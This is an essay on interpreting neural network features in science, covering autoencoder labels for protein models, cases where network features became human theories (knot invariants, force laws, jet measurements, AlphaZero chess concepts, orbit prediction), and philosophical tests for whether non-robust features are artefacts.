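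Autoencoders also leave some activity unexplained, since x̂ never exactly equals x. When Simon and Zou steered ESM-2, they added the difference back before the model continued, so the output still depended partly on activity that the dictionary did not describe. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a LessWrong post, compares a protein model's activity at every pair of positions in a sequence and concludes that such models contain unusual features that autoencoders may not capture reliably.

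A single concept can also be split across several features. Pleiades represents fragment lengths along a U-shaped curve, which a dictionary of straight directions can cover only in pieces. This may be why several features tracked the same quantity.

Labels can fail even for ordinary text, where people can easily check them. In a January 2026 paper, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested published autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open language model. They reproduced the basic results of earlier work, but found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They point out that automatic labels are based only on when a feature is active, not on what it does to the output.

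In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an automatic description linked a feature to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but further tests showed that the feature depended mainly on informal French. The paper's system writes up to four revised descriptions of each feature and tests them on new text. A revision beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But if all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would still come first 80% of the time. The French example is therefore better evidence for testing descriptions than these percentages are.

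These problems would matter less if researchers could interpret neurons directly, because neurons are part of the network and do not vary with the autoencoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that they can, and find that short descriptions predict what neurons in language models do. It is unclear whether this holds for scientific models, since few neurons in ESM-2 matched a known concept on Simon and Zou's measure.

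Even an accurate label would describe the network rather than the cell. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) contrast the protein results with research on models of gene activity in single cells. The internal patterns of those models reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. The models also do no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of experimental changes.

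### How the search for names hides non-human features

Suppose a network has 1,000 features, and biologists can name 300 of them. If researchers report only the features that match a known concept, they will report the same 300 whether or not the other 700 exist.

Selection for familiar concepts can begin before anyone labels a feature. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and chose the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot concepts. They could therefore have rejected an autoencoder that captured unfamiliar patterns better. They also excluded features that were strongly active on too few proteins from the automatic descriptions, so rare patterns were less likely to be described.

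Existing databases also offer a limited number of names for features. By 2025, a leading database of short protein motifs listed only about 350, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Haque and colleagues note that antibodies have even fewer labelled examples than proteins in general. A language model can write descriptions that no database contains, but it can only use concepts it can put into words.

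Much of this research assumes what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. A long list of readable features is poor evidence for this principle if researchers were looking for readable features.

Adams and colleagues recognise the problem, and their method reduces it by ranking features by how well they predict something before anyone tries to name them. They found the alanine feature this way. Goodfire also began with the features that mattered most to the diagnosis. Researchers could go further by switching off all the unlabelled features in a model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. A large loss would mean that the model depends on features nobody has named, though it would not show that people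 could never name them.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving a machine's concepts new names, partly for psychological reasons. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A biologist could likewise give the alanine feature a new name without implying that it is a membrane signal.

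They also argue that a good word has the right level of detail. A complete account of a network's arithmetic is too specific to reuse elsewhere, while a summary of its behaviour is too vague to predict much.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but argue that a short new word is easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also expect models' concepts to diverge from human ones once models exceed human abilities, because such models will do things that people do not yet know how to do. This is their reply to the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway.

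In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Two of the words stood for human concepts. One controlled the length of the model's answers, and the other made them more varied. A third word stood for the model's own measure of a good answer, and the researchers used it to study which answers the model rates highly.

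This method does not transfer directly to a protein model, whose vocabulary consists of amino acids and which cannot answer questions in English. A new word must also refer to something stable, which rules out features that disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder.

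## Turning network features into human theories

Researchers have turned what networks learned into a theorem about knots, equations for physical forces, an overlooked measurement for particle physics and, perhaps, better moves in chess. Every attempt that produced a formula started with quantities or assumptions that people supplied. The chess study didn't need these, but its players learned from examples, and nobody has managed to state exactly what they learned.

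### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with many numbers. One of them, the signature σ, is a whole number that comes from algebra, while others describe the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, a 2021 article in *Nature*, describes how mathematicians and machine-learning researchers looked for a connection between the two kinds. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, sets out the work in eleven steps, which come down to six:

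1. The mathematicians chose about 12 geometric quantities and calculated them, along with the signature, for 2.7 million knots.
2. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right 78% of the time, so some connection had to exist.
3. Using feature attribution, they cut the inputs to three without losing much accuracy.
4. They combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which predicted the signature with 78% accuracy on its own.
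5. They conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a linear function of the volume. They then generated about 36,000 knots of a kind that might break this rule, and some did.
6. They revised the conjecture and proved it.

To picture the slope, imagine cutting open the surface of a tube around the knot and laying it flat as a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and has length λ. The other goes once around the tube, and a complex number μ gives its length and direction. The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

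slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

One knot with 12 crossings has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the knot's signature is −8. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved that for every knot K of the type they studied,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here vol is the volume and c is a constant, which their experiments suggest could be as small as 0.3. The injectivity radius, inj, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path.

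The volume alone is not enough to bound the gap between a knot's slope and twice its signature. If three strands that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full twist lowers the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8. The gap therefore grows by about 1 per twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

*Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024) reports that the theorem surprised some topologists because the geometric and algebraic quantities had seemed to be of different kinds. Davies and colleagues also used the theorem to learn about the surfaces that a knot can bound in four dimensions, which seems to be the first time this type of geometry has given information about them.

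Davis accepts the mathematics but argues that the network contributed little to it. The network showed that a connection existed and which three inputs mattered. People chose the candidates, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. He thinks ordinary statistics would probably have done as well, since there were only 12 inputs and millions of examples.

Other evidence supports this. Davies and colleagues started from a plot of the signature against the real part of μ, which showed an unexpected curved relationship. Anyone who chose to plot those two numbers could have seen it. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes a later automated search of a knot database, in which the most interesting results were again relations between individual quantities. *KAN* (2024) applies a different type of network to the same problem and suggests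 that many discoveries of this sort are possible on a laptop.

The knot result is good evidence that a network can help people decide where to look. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls a network used this way a "focusing lens". The result is weaker evidence that people can read a network's features, because the inputs all had names already and the mathematicians did not need to know how the network combined them.

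The network played a larger role in the *Nature* article's other result. For two elements of a symmetric group, mathematicians can draw a graph with up to hundreds of thousands of points and calculate a short polynomial. A long-standing conjecture holds that the graph alone determines the polynomial. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy from the whole graph, and with 95.6% to 99% accuracy from a part of it suggested by earlier research. The network's internal states then indicated that one type of connection in the graph mattered, which the mathematicians had not expected. This led them to a formula and a proof that it works for at least one way of dividing up each graph, but not to a method for finding that division. Davis agrees that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here, because the graphs were too large and their relation to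 the polynomial too complex.

### Equations from the parts of a network

Physicists usually translate network features into theories with symbolic regression. A program combines variables and operations such as addition and division into many formulas, and favours short ones that fit the data well. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search soon becomes impractical.

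Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search smaller by designing a network in separate parts. To predict how a particle i will accelerate, one part computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages for particle i, and another part converts the total into an acceleration:

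aᵢ = φ( vᵢ, Σⱼ ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ) )

Here v describes a particle, ψ computes the messages and φ computes the acceleration. A physicist does much the same thing by calculating the force between each pair, adding the forces and dividing by the mass. If ψ and φ each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of a billion billion combinations.

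This works only if the messages resemble forces. Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles that attract each other with an inverse-square force in two dimensions, then used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well the numbers in the messages matched weighted sums of the true force's components. When each message had 100 numbers, R² was 0.004. Limiting messages to two numbers, as many as there were dimensions, raised R² to 0.993. Penalising large messages instead gave 0.990 for this force but only 0.004 for electric charges.

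The researchers got the force by limiting the room the network had for messages, rather than finding it ready-made in an ordinary version of the network. Symbolic regression then recovered many, but not all, of the force laws behind the simulations.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe, dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. From a network trained on 215,854 halos they extracted

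δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

where δ is the excess density, M is a halo's mass and the Cs are fitted constants. The term eᵢ adds up contributions from neighbouring halos, with more weight for heavier and nearer ones. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. The new formula has seven constants and the older one three, so some of the improvement may come from flexibility. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why mass and distance matter, but left some of the other differences for later work.

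They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and tested the network and the formula on those. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training halos to 0.142 on the dense ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula had omitted part of what the network learned, and that part improved predictions on the training halos but not on the dense ones.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to real observations. They used 30 years of data on 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network had one adjustable number for each body, and they built in two of Newton's laws of motion:

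- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its number, which therefore acts as its mass.

The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. Symbolic regression on 500 examples gave Newton's law of gravitation as the best formula. Lemos and colleagues then used this formula to fit the masses again. The new masses were almost exactly right, and the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network had.

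This shows that the method works on noisy, incomplete data, but it is a less demanding test of discovery because people who already knew the answer chose which assumptions to build in. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. They describe the program's output as a set of candidate formulas, none of which is guaranteed to be the perfect equation.

### A seventh measurement for particle jets

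Colliding protons can produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Some jets come from a W boson, a heavy particle that quickly decays, and others from a single quark or gluon. To tell them apart, physicists had combined six measurements they understood, which gave an AUC of 0.9504. A network that took images of simulated jets as input reached 0.9531. The gap was small but persistent. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) wanted to know what information the network was using.

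They compared the decisions of two classifiers, f and g, by taking a W jet x and an ordinary jet x′ and checking whether both classifiers put them in the same order:

agreement = probability that f(x) − f(x′) and g(x) − g(x′) have the same sign

An agreement of 1 means that the classifiers always order such pairs alike, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. The search then had three steps:

1. Find the pairs that the image network and the six measurements order differently.
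2. From 7,545 candidate measurements, choose the one that agrees best with the image network on those pairs.
3. Train a small network on the six measurements plus the new one.

| Classifier | AUC | Agreement with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Six known measurements | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six plus the new one | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| 488 measurements | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Image network | 0.9531 | 1 |

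The chosen measurement adds up a product over every set of four cells in the image:

Σ zₐ² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θₐb θ_bc θₐc θₐd)

Here z is a cell's share of the jet's momentum, and θ is the angle between two cells. Squaring z gives more weight to energetic particles. The product is zero unless the particles travel in at least three directions, so the measurement detects departures from the two-pronged shape typical of W jets. Physicists studying these jets had overlooked this kind of measurement.

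Adding the seventh measurement closed the gap in accuracy but hardly changed how often the two classifiers agreed. They still ordered about 3% of pairs differently, so a human-readable model can match a network's accuracy without making the same decisions. Some of this disagreement may be chance, since two copies of the image network trained from different starting weights would presumably disagree on some pairs too.

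The choice of measurement was not unique either, since counting the particles in the jet did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that the complicated measurement helps recognise W jets while the count helps recognise ordinary ones, and that the two have a similar effect on the final decisions. A researcher who looked only at the top-ranked measurement would have found only one of these explanations.

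The network was still useful as a guide. When Faucett and colleagues started again from just two basic properties of each jet and chose new measurements by how well they matched the true labels, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look so much like ordinary ones that no measurement can classify them correctly, and a search guided by the labels keeps returning to these jets. A search guided by the network's decisions avoided most of them and reached an AUC of 0.9528 with seven measurements.

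### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

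They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that involved few neurons and separated the chosen line from the others at every step. Each such direction was a candidate concept, and they filtered the candidates in two ways.

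Schut and colleagues first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in the relevant positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of those left.

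Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no explanations and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
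|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

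It is unclear why the grandmasters improved, because Schut and colleagues had no comparison group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They did use a similar control for the student programs, which learned more from a concept's own positions than from random ones. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, but they consider this explanation less likely because grandmasters search for unobvious moves all the time.

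One puzzle shows how hard the concepts are to describe. The grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

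Every element of that plan has a name in ordinary chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero is novel in how it combines these elements and in which positions. They admit that it is unclear what all the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use a concept they could not define. That would meet the test for a missing concept, which is that people can pick out new examples without being able to say what unites them.

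In other chess networks, human concepts may become harder to find in the deeper layers, where they would matter most. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper ones with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers might still represent these concepts in a form that the test missed.

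### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned why planets move as they do. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

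Vafa and colleagues then trained their model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

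These results show that the transformer was not applying Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues confirmed this by training it on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states, and its answers often differed when the states were similar. The symbolic regression results do not mean that the transformer had learned five strange laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula.

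The transformer hardly needed Newton's law, because the simulation left out the forces between planets. Each planet followed an ellipse around its sun, so a network could predict the next position by continuing the curve. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When a network reconstructed the board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Training rewarded these networks for predicting the next move, and they kept enough information about the board to do that.

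*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols didn't indicate which intervals were next to each other, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

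Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions each network could see, then tested how well a weighted sum of its internal activity matched various physical quantities:

| Past positions visible | Fit to the force (R²) | Fit to the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
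| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network represented the orbit as an ellipse, much as Johannes Kepler did. With 2 positions, it represented the force, as Isaac Newton did. The Keplerian network had learned a human feature, but researchers looking only for forces would have counted it as a failure. It also made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing networks by accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's.

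This success depended on already knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's law needs only the current and previous ones, and they tested for forces because they knew forces mattered. They acknowledge that their networks do not output an equation and that their test requires people to know what to look for.

### What people had to supply

| Case | What people supplied | Answer known in advance? | Result |
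|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | 12 geometric quantities | No | A new quantity and a theorem |
| Simulated forces | Pairwise structure, small messages | Yes | Many of the known laws |
| Dark matter | Pairwise structure, halo properties | No | A new formula, partly unexplained |
| Solar system | Two laws of motion | Yes | The law of gravitation and the masses |
| Particle jets | 7,545 candidate measurements | No | An overlooked type of measurement |
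| Chess | Human games for comparison | No | Higher scores, no definition |
| Orbits (Vafa and colleagues) | Positions, then examples of forces | Yes | No consistent law |
| Orbits (Liu and colleagues) | A limit of two past positions | Yes | Forces inside the network, no equation |

The work on knots, dark matter and jets produced something new without prior knowledge of the answer, but these cases all had a good stock of human quantities to draw on. A formula can contain only the variables and operations that the search allows, so these methods find new combinations of familiar things. For example, the natural slope is a new ratio of two lengths that topologists already knew how to calculate. A feature that no such combination could express would appear in the results only as accuracy or decisions that the formula failed to reproduce.

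Posner and colleagues conclude from the failure with orbits that researchers cannot simply extract explanations after training, and must encourage a network to form them while it learns. The physics cases partly support this, because forces appeared clearly only when the researchers restricted the messages or the number of past positions. But the networks for knots and jets had no such restrictions, and researchers compensated with experts' lists of candidates, much as eye specialists used known anatomy to turn attention maps of the retina into hypotheses. Neither approach has much to start from in a field without good candidates or a trusted structure to build into the network.

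The cases also differ in whether people still need the network at the end. Anyone can check the knot theorem from its proof, and astronomers can test a law of gravitation against observations. The dark-matter formula and the jet measurement come from simulations, so researchers still have to test them against data from real galaxies and detectors. In the chess study, researchers used AlphaZero as the standard for correct answers. This is reasonable because it plays better than the grandmasters, but few sciences have such a reliable standard.

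## Signal, noise or artefact

When a network predicts well from a feature nobody understands, researchers have to judge whether the feature belongs to the thing they are studying. In the debate over adversarial examples, people have mostly argued either that the network has picked up noise or that its features are part of what Ilyas and colleagues call the "inherent geometry of the data". Buckner argues for a third possibility, that some of these features are artefacts, which predict well but come partly from the network itself.

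### Green and grue

Buckner starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But after t, the first predicts green emeralds and the second predicts blue ones.

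Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if its past instances give us reason to expect more of the same. It is hard to say why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. "Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a time, but so would a definition of "green" written by someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t or green after it). That person would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. As Buckner tells it, Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in the way we already classify things, which could be a historical accident.

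Networks face the same problem in training. Shape and location distinguished stars from moons equally well in every training picture, and nothing in those pictures showed which would also work on other pictures.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. Our ancestors survived partly by noticing similarities that mattered, so the features that strike us as natural are probably reliable. This gives us a reason to start from them, but it doesn't show that the features we fail to notice are unreliable. Quine expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal". Chemists have already done so in many cases, such as when they classify diamond and graphite as forms of carbon even though the two look nothing alike.

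Buckner suggests that deep networks may give science a different starting point. People did not evolve to predict how proteins fold, so a useful feature in that field might well mean nothing to us. If it improved scientists' prediction and control, Quine's own reasoning would support using it.

Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, as a formal method of induction, needs conceptual or theoretical resources to start. In image classification, people chose both the photographs and the categories, so any unfamiliar features a network finds had to predict categories that people chose.

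### Colours that people cannot see

Buckner argues that we cannot dismiss a network's feature as an artefact just because people cannot see it. Buckner's example is bird plumage, which has real features that are invisible to us. People normally have three types of colour-detecting cell, but many birds have four, and the fourth responds to violet or ultraviolet light. Two patches of plumage that look equally dull to us can therefore look very different to another bird, which may be why a mating display works. An ornithologist who relied on eyesight alone would miss the difference.

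The example is persuasive partly because we can check it without relying on a bird's vision. The feathers reflect the same light whoever is looking, and an instrument that measures reflected light at each wavelength will detect the difference between the two patches. But for most non-robust features in photographs, the only detectors so far are other networks.

### Patterns that come from the method

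As a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself has not changed. This is the Doppler effect. A naive listener might conclude that the driver had switched to a lower note. A listener who understands the effect can use it to calculate the train's speed:

v = c · (f₁ − f₂) / (f₁ + f₂)

Here c is the speed of sound, and f₁ and f₂ are the pitches heard as the train approaches and recedes. If the pitches are 439 and 368 hertz, and sound travels at 340 metres per second, the train is moving at about 30 metres per second. Weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast something is approaching.

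Buckner's other main example, the Gibbs phenomenon, is closer to machine learning. Engineers often approximate a signal by a sum of smooth waves, called a Fourier series. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum of the first N waves is

(4/π) · [ sin x + sin(3x)/3 + … + sin((2N − 1)x)/(2N − 1) ]

This sum overshoots the signal just after it jumps to 1. The peak is 1.18 with either 5 or 125 waves. Adding waves moves the peak closer to the jump, from a twentieth of a cycle away to a five-hundredth, but no finite number of waves removes the overshoot.

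The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the signal jumps, but not to how high the signal is. Buckner imagines applying a Fourier series to a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The overshoot may help someone measure the heart rate by making the sharp changes in each beat stand out, but someone who used the height of the peak to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. People need to know where the artefact comes from to tell whether it will inform or mislead them.

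It seems clearer to define an artefact by how it arises, and to ask separately whether anyone should use it. Some definitions cover only unwanted patterns, which has odd results. Buckner gives the example of the director J. J. Abrams, who deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares. On such a definition, the flares would not be artefacts, because Abrams wanted them.

### Ensembles and containments

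Buckner wants researchers to begin by sorting non-robust features into types, and he builds on two that Goh described in 2019. Goh studied simple features, each a weighted sum of the pixel values that he rescaled to have a variance of one. For these, the usefulness of a feature under attack is

𝔼[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

where a is the list of weights, ‖a‖ is its length, s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before rescaling, and ε is the limit on the total change to the image. The first term measures how well the feature predicts the label, and the second how much of that an attacker can take away.

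Goh first looked at the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The fragile directions were also the less useful ones, so he had to construct features that were both useful and fragile, which he did in two ways.

One way to get a useful but fragile feature is to combine many features that are fragile and nearly useless on their own. Goh calls the result an ensemble. In the earlier example, each of the 10,000 weak clues has a usefulness of only 0.04, but their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.97. An attack that shifts every number by 0.08 lowers this to −0.97.

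The other is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, called a containment. For example, r is +1 or −1 and matches the label perfectly, while u is faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the label. Multiplying u by 100, adding it to r and rescaling the result gives a mixture with a usefulness of 0.71. An attacker who changes u by just 0.05 lowers the usefulness to about −2.8. The mixture's usefulness comes only from r, and its fragility only from u. Engstrom and colleagues call such features "contaminated" in their introduction to the *Distill* discussion.

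Buckner compares containments to "grue", since both seem gerrymandered. He would treat containments as unwanted artefacts, because a more reliable feature can always replace them, but he might keep ensembles. He mistakenly describes ensembles as robust, when Goh's are useful but non-robust. A scientist who keeps an ensemble therefore has to accept that a small systematic change, such as one a new scanner might introduce, could reverse its prediction.

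If every non-robust feature were a containment, the case for alien features would fail, because all the information would come from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their fixed-target experiment rules out containments as an explanation of their results. In a containment, the small alteration can flip only the useless noise, so the robust part still indicates the original class. A new network would learn to connect that part with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary photographs, but the new networks did far better than chance. Containments therefore cannot account for the result, though real networks may still have many of them. Goh had already granted that the experiment distinguishes the two types, though he considers it an open problem to define robust features in a way that does the same.

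Goh's types describe how a feature combines other features, not where those features come from, so sorting features into these types would not identify artefacts. For example, ten thousand faint traces left by one brand of camera would form an ensemble, even though they are artefacts.

A fragile feature might also be a small part of something people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that networks respond to small details, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that belong to larger, robust patterns. They trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on "robustified" CIFAR-10 images, in which only robust features should be useful. A network that had learned features unrelated to the robust ones should do no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Networks trained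 on random targets scored 21% to 23%, and those trained on fixed targets scored 11% to 14%.

Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-target scores as a minimum, because the visible content counts against the network in that test. But the scores are only slightly above chance, and if Crawford and colleagues are right that robustified images still contain non-robust features, the networks may also have used those. Springer and colleagues' idea is still plausible. If it holds for even some features, we need a third category besides artefacts and alien patterns, for features such as a cat's whiskers.

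### Tracing a feature to a design choice

Buckner also wants researchers to find out which design choices produce which features. He takes as his example earlier work on the faint checkerboard pattern that often appeared in pictures from early image-generating networks. These networks build up a picture from small overlapping patches. If each patch is three pixels wide and starts two pixels after the previous one, every second pixel falls in two patches instead of one. Once researchers had traced the pattern to this step, they could predict it and design a replacement step that reduced it.

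Nobody has traced non-robust features to a single component in this way. Networks trained on robustified images are fairly robust, which Engstrom and colleagues take as evidence that none of the usual components makes a network vulnerable regardless of its training data. But they allow that only certain designs may be able to learn some non-robust features.

If a feature vanishes when a network's design changes, it may have been an artefact of the old design, or it may be a real property that only the old design could detect. The ultraviolet pattern on a bird's feathers, for example, is real even though human eyes can't see it. Researchers could identify the checkerboard pattern as an artefact because they could explain how uneven overlap creates it whatever the picture shows. Without such an explanation, a link between a design and a feature fits both possibilities.

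### When several networks agree

Sociologists often lack a fully trustworthy method, so they study the same question with several independent methods and have more confidence in an answer those methods support. This is called triangulation. Buckner suggests doing the same with networks, by varying the design and training settings and treating a feature that keeps appearing as less likely to be an artefact. He notes, however, that researchers who don't know which choices produce which features won't know what to vary.

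Triangulation also depends on the methods being independent. Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of being real, and each method reports real features 90% of the time and spurious ones 30% of the time. One report triples the odds that the feature is real, from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the probability to 25%. Four independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, which raises the probability to 90%. If the four methods share a flaw and always err together, the probability stays at 25% after all four reports.

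*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, argues for taking agreement between networks seriously by comparing them to computer programs. Different hastily written programs would be unlikely to have the same bug, so when different networks make the same mistake, coincidence seems a poor explanation.

But networks have much more in common than unrelated programs do. They often train on the same photographs and labels, and minimize the same kind of loss. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlated data were enough to make small, separately trained networks share the same weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between network designs but poorly between learning methods. Agreement among ordinary classifiers is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be.

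Networks are more likely to share a flaw when they are built on the same foundation model. Developers now build many specialised models, including medical ones, on a few foundation models. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* warns that if a foundation model relies on a quirk of data quality, the models built on it can inherit the flaw. Ten such models might therefore agree only because they all inherited the same flaw.

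Researchers should therefore vary whatever they suspect of causing an artefact. Trying different network designs can expose an artefact of one design, but not an artefact of the camera, because all the networks learn from the camera's pictures. Cameras leave traces when they sharpen edges and compress files. If these traces differed between photographs of ships and frogs, networks of any design could learn them. To rule this out, researchers would need photographs taken with different equipment, and ideally a measurement that involves no network.

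### Changing the feature and watching the world

Buckner proposes another test in the preprint, though not in the published article. Scientists usually want to control what they study, so if changing a feature predictably changes the phenomenon, the feature is probably not a mere artefact.

For example, when he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of view. He had no other visual migraines while he lived there, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest. But taking medicine to prevent it would have changed nothing about the forest. Colour can pass the same test, though some philosophers have thought the mind projects it onto things. Changing a surface's colour can greatly alter how much of the sun's heat it absorbs, which matters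 in climate models.

Passing this test is strong evidence that a feature is real, but failing it is weaker evidence against the feature, because many real signs are effects of the thing they indicate. Altering the vessels in a man's retina would not change his sex, for example, but the vessels are still part of his anatomy. Astronomers cannot run the test on distant galaxies, because they cannot intervene on them. Buckner accepts that the requirement "might be too strong", since some sciences may only be able to check that a pattern holds across many situations.

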